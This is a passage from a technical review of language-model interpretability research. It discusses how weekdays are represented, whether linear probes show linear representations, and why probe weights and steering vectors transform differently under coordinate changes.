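They fitted a smooth ring through the seven days and moved the hidden state around it in layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The output changed more smoothly when they intervened in layer 28, near the end of the model. They then looked for anything that the gaps between days might represent.

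- **Time of day:** in prompts such as "It was 3 pm on Monday", the hour shifted the position around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step outside the plane moved it up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.
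- **Uncertainty:** prompts split evenly between two days did not produce positions halfway between them. The hidden states stayed near one day or the other, but 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre.
- **Ordinary text:** in nearly 50,000 web excerpts ending in a day, the earlier text moved all seven possible days together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

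This evidence favours seven separate states, which Gupta and colleagues call spokes. Their sensitivity measurements are the weakest part of the evidence, because some of the pattern comes from having seven separate output words. Gupta and colleagues also point out that days of the week are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour might behave differently.

The spokes partly restore the idea of concepts as directions. Each day has its own direction, and a less certain day has a shorter vector, which fits Olah's looser definition, where scaling a feature changes its intensity. The spokes also complicate the claim that the weekday feature is irreducible. A strict reading of Engels and colleagues' definition would count seven spokes as reducible, because each spoke lies on its own line and no two occur together. Engels and colleagues used a graded version of the test, on which the circle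 scored well, and noted that continuity would strengthen their case. Seven unrelated directions would still not explain the calendar order.

### What a successful probe shows

Since a probe can read the year from a rippled curve, its success leaves the shape of the representation open. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, contrast two possibilities. In a "linear world model", the features that a network computes are

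f(x) = Wz + μ + ε

where z lists the hidden factors, such as an object's position, and the remainder ε has little variance. In a "kernel machine", the network expands its input into a large number of non-linear features. A weighted sum of enough such features can approximate almost any smooth function, even if the features are random, so a probe can recover z although most of the variance has nothing to do with it.

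They showed this using simulated data with two hidden factors. A linear probe on an untrained network recovered both factors almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. They therefore propose three further tests.

- **Reverse prediction:** how much of the variance in the features can a linear function of the factors predict?
- **Spectral concentration:** are the directions in which the features vary most linear in the factors?
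- **Transfer:** does a probe trained in one setting work in another?

In the simulation, reverse prediction explained about 20 per cent of the variance in wide untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, it explained 78 per cent in networks trained without weight decay and 99 per cent in networks trained with it. Probes were equally accurate on both kinds of trained network. This result supports the suggestion that weight decay helps keep linear structure prominent, because weight decay penalises the large weights needed to read a factor from a low-variance direction.

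They then tested image models, mainly Meta's DINOv3, on drawings of people and animals in two visual styles. Probes for position explained 88 per cent of the variance in the true positions when trained on the model's features, and 66 per cent when trained on an untrained copy's features with a well-chosen penalty. The positions explained only 18 per cent of the variance in the trained model's features and 2 per cent in the untrained one's. From the smallest DINOv3 model to the largest, probe accuracy rose, but the share of feature variance explained by the positions fell from 26 to 17 per cent. When they trained a probe on one style and tested it on the other, its predictions had a correlation with the true positions of 0.65 for the trained model and 0.23 for the untrained one. They conclude that these models lie between the two pictures.

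Training clearly adds structure that a random network lacks, so the probes detect something learned. But the results depended on the data. On two standard benchmarks, the trained model was easier to probe than the untrained one but scored lower on reverse prediction. Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, and the three tests are stricter than most versions of the linear representation hypothesis require.

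Suppose a language model has 100 independent concepts, each with its own perpendicular direction and the same variance. Gender then explains only 1 per cent of the total variance. To allow for this, Kutluozen and colleagues divide the score by the highest value any single factor could reach, which gives gender the maximum score of 1. But if one other concept has ten times the variance, gender's score falls to 0.1, although gender is exactly as linear as before. The researchers acknowledge that their measures of variance undervalue sparse or weak directions, and that a factor encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low.

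Reverse prediction has another limitation in the last layer of a language model. The invertible matrices that preserve every next-token probability also preserve the accuracy of the best linear probe, but they change the shares of variance. The next-token probabilities therefore don't determine whether a model counts as a linear world model.

### Probes and steering vectors transform differently

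Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise this concern in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A group action here is a rule for how an object changes when the coordinates change. If a matrix A multiplies every hidden state, a displacement v, such as the difference between two hidden states, becomes Av. A probe w must instead be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep its scores the same. Software stores both v and w as lists of d numbers, so they are easy to confuse.

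Yao and colleagues prove that no nonzero rule for turning probes into displacements respects every invertible change of coordinates. Doubling all the hidden states halves each probe w and doubles each displacement. A rule given by a matrix T would therefore have to satisfy T(w/2) = 2Tw, which forces Tw to be zero. An inner product provides a rule, but it respects only rotations and reflections, or also uniform scaling if only the direction matters.

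A probe that detects truthfulness is therefore not evidence that adding its weights to a hidden state will make a model more truthful, unless the researcher also justifies an inner product. In the altered four-word model, for example, adding the gender probe also changed royalty. Yao and colleagues find the same confusion between probes and steering vectors in published work, including a study that compared the two by cosine similarity and added both to hidden states. In their study of how models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues used one vector as two kinds of object. They added it to hidden states, so its length mattered, and they also removed its direction from hidden states, an operation that does not depend on length.

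Whether the angle between two vectors is meaningful also depends on where in the model they are. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with a key vector from another by taking their dot product. In a standard head, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. This can change the angles between keys without changing the function that the model computes. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses those angles to decide which keys to discard, so two models that compute the same function could discard different keys. The change doesn't affect the main stream of hidden states between layers, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

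One of the three objections Yao and colleagues answer is that only rotations and reflections should be allowed, since these change probes and displacements in the same way. But the architecture can allow other changes that leave predictions the same. For example, many transformers multiply each entry of the last hidden state by a learned scale. Doubling one scale and halving the matching entry of every token vector changes angles but not predictions.

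Another objection is that training produces one particular model, and the angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that a more general conclusion requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do. The last objection is that Park and colleagues had already stated their inner product explicitly, so the proposal only relabels familiar assumptions. Yao and colleagues respond that naming the inner product turns the dispute over whitening into the precise question of which inner product is right. Park's group has since drawn much the same distinction in its work on dual steering.

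Adding the same steering vector can work on one input and fail on another. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that concepts have fixed directions, but not that independent concepts are orthogonal. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Each input has an ideal displacement towards a text that expresses the target concept. A steering vector estimated from many examples deviates from this displacement, and the deviation may strengthen the target concept or its competitors. Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of the deviation for an individual input, but not which concepts it strengthens. Experiments with 100 concepts and several models fitted this account.

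The argument from dimensions proves that some concepts must overlap, but not that they overlap much. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with as many dimensions as a language model's, so the overlaps would matter mainly when many of them add up or when related concepts share a direction.

The causal inner product is still the most principled way to convert a probe into a steering vector. But Park and colleagues compute it from the covariance of the output layer's token vectors. An inner layer has no token vectors of its own, so researchers who steer there with a probe's weights have to justify their inner product another way.
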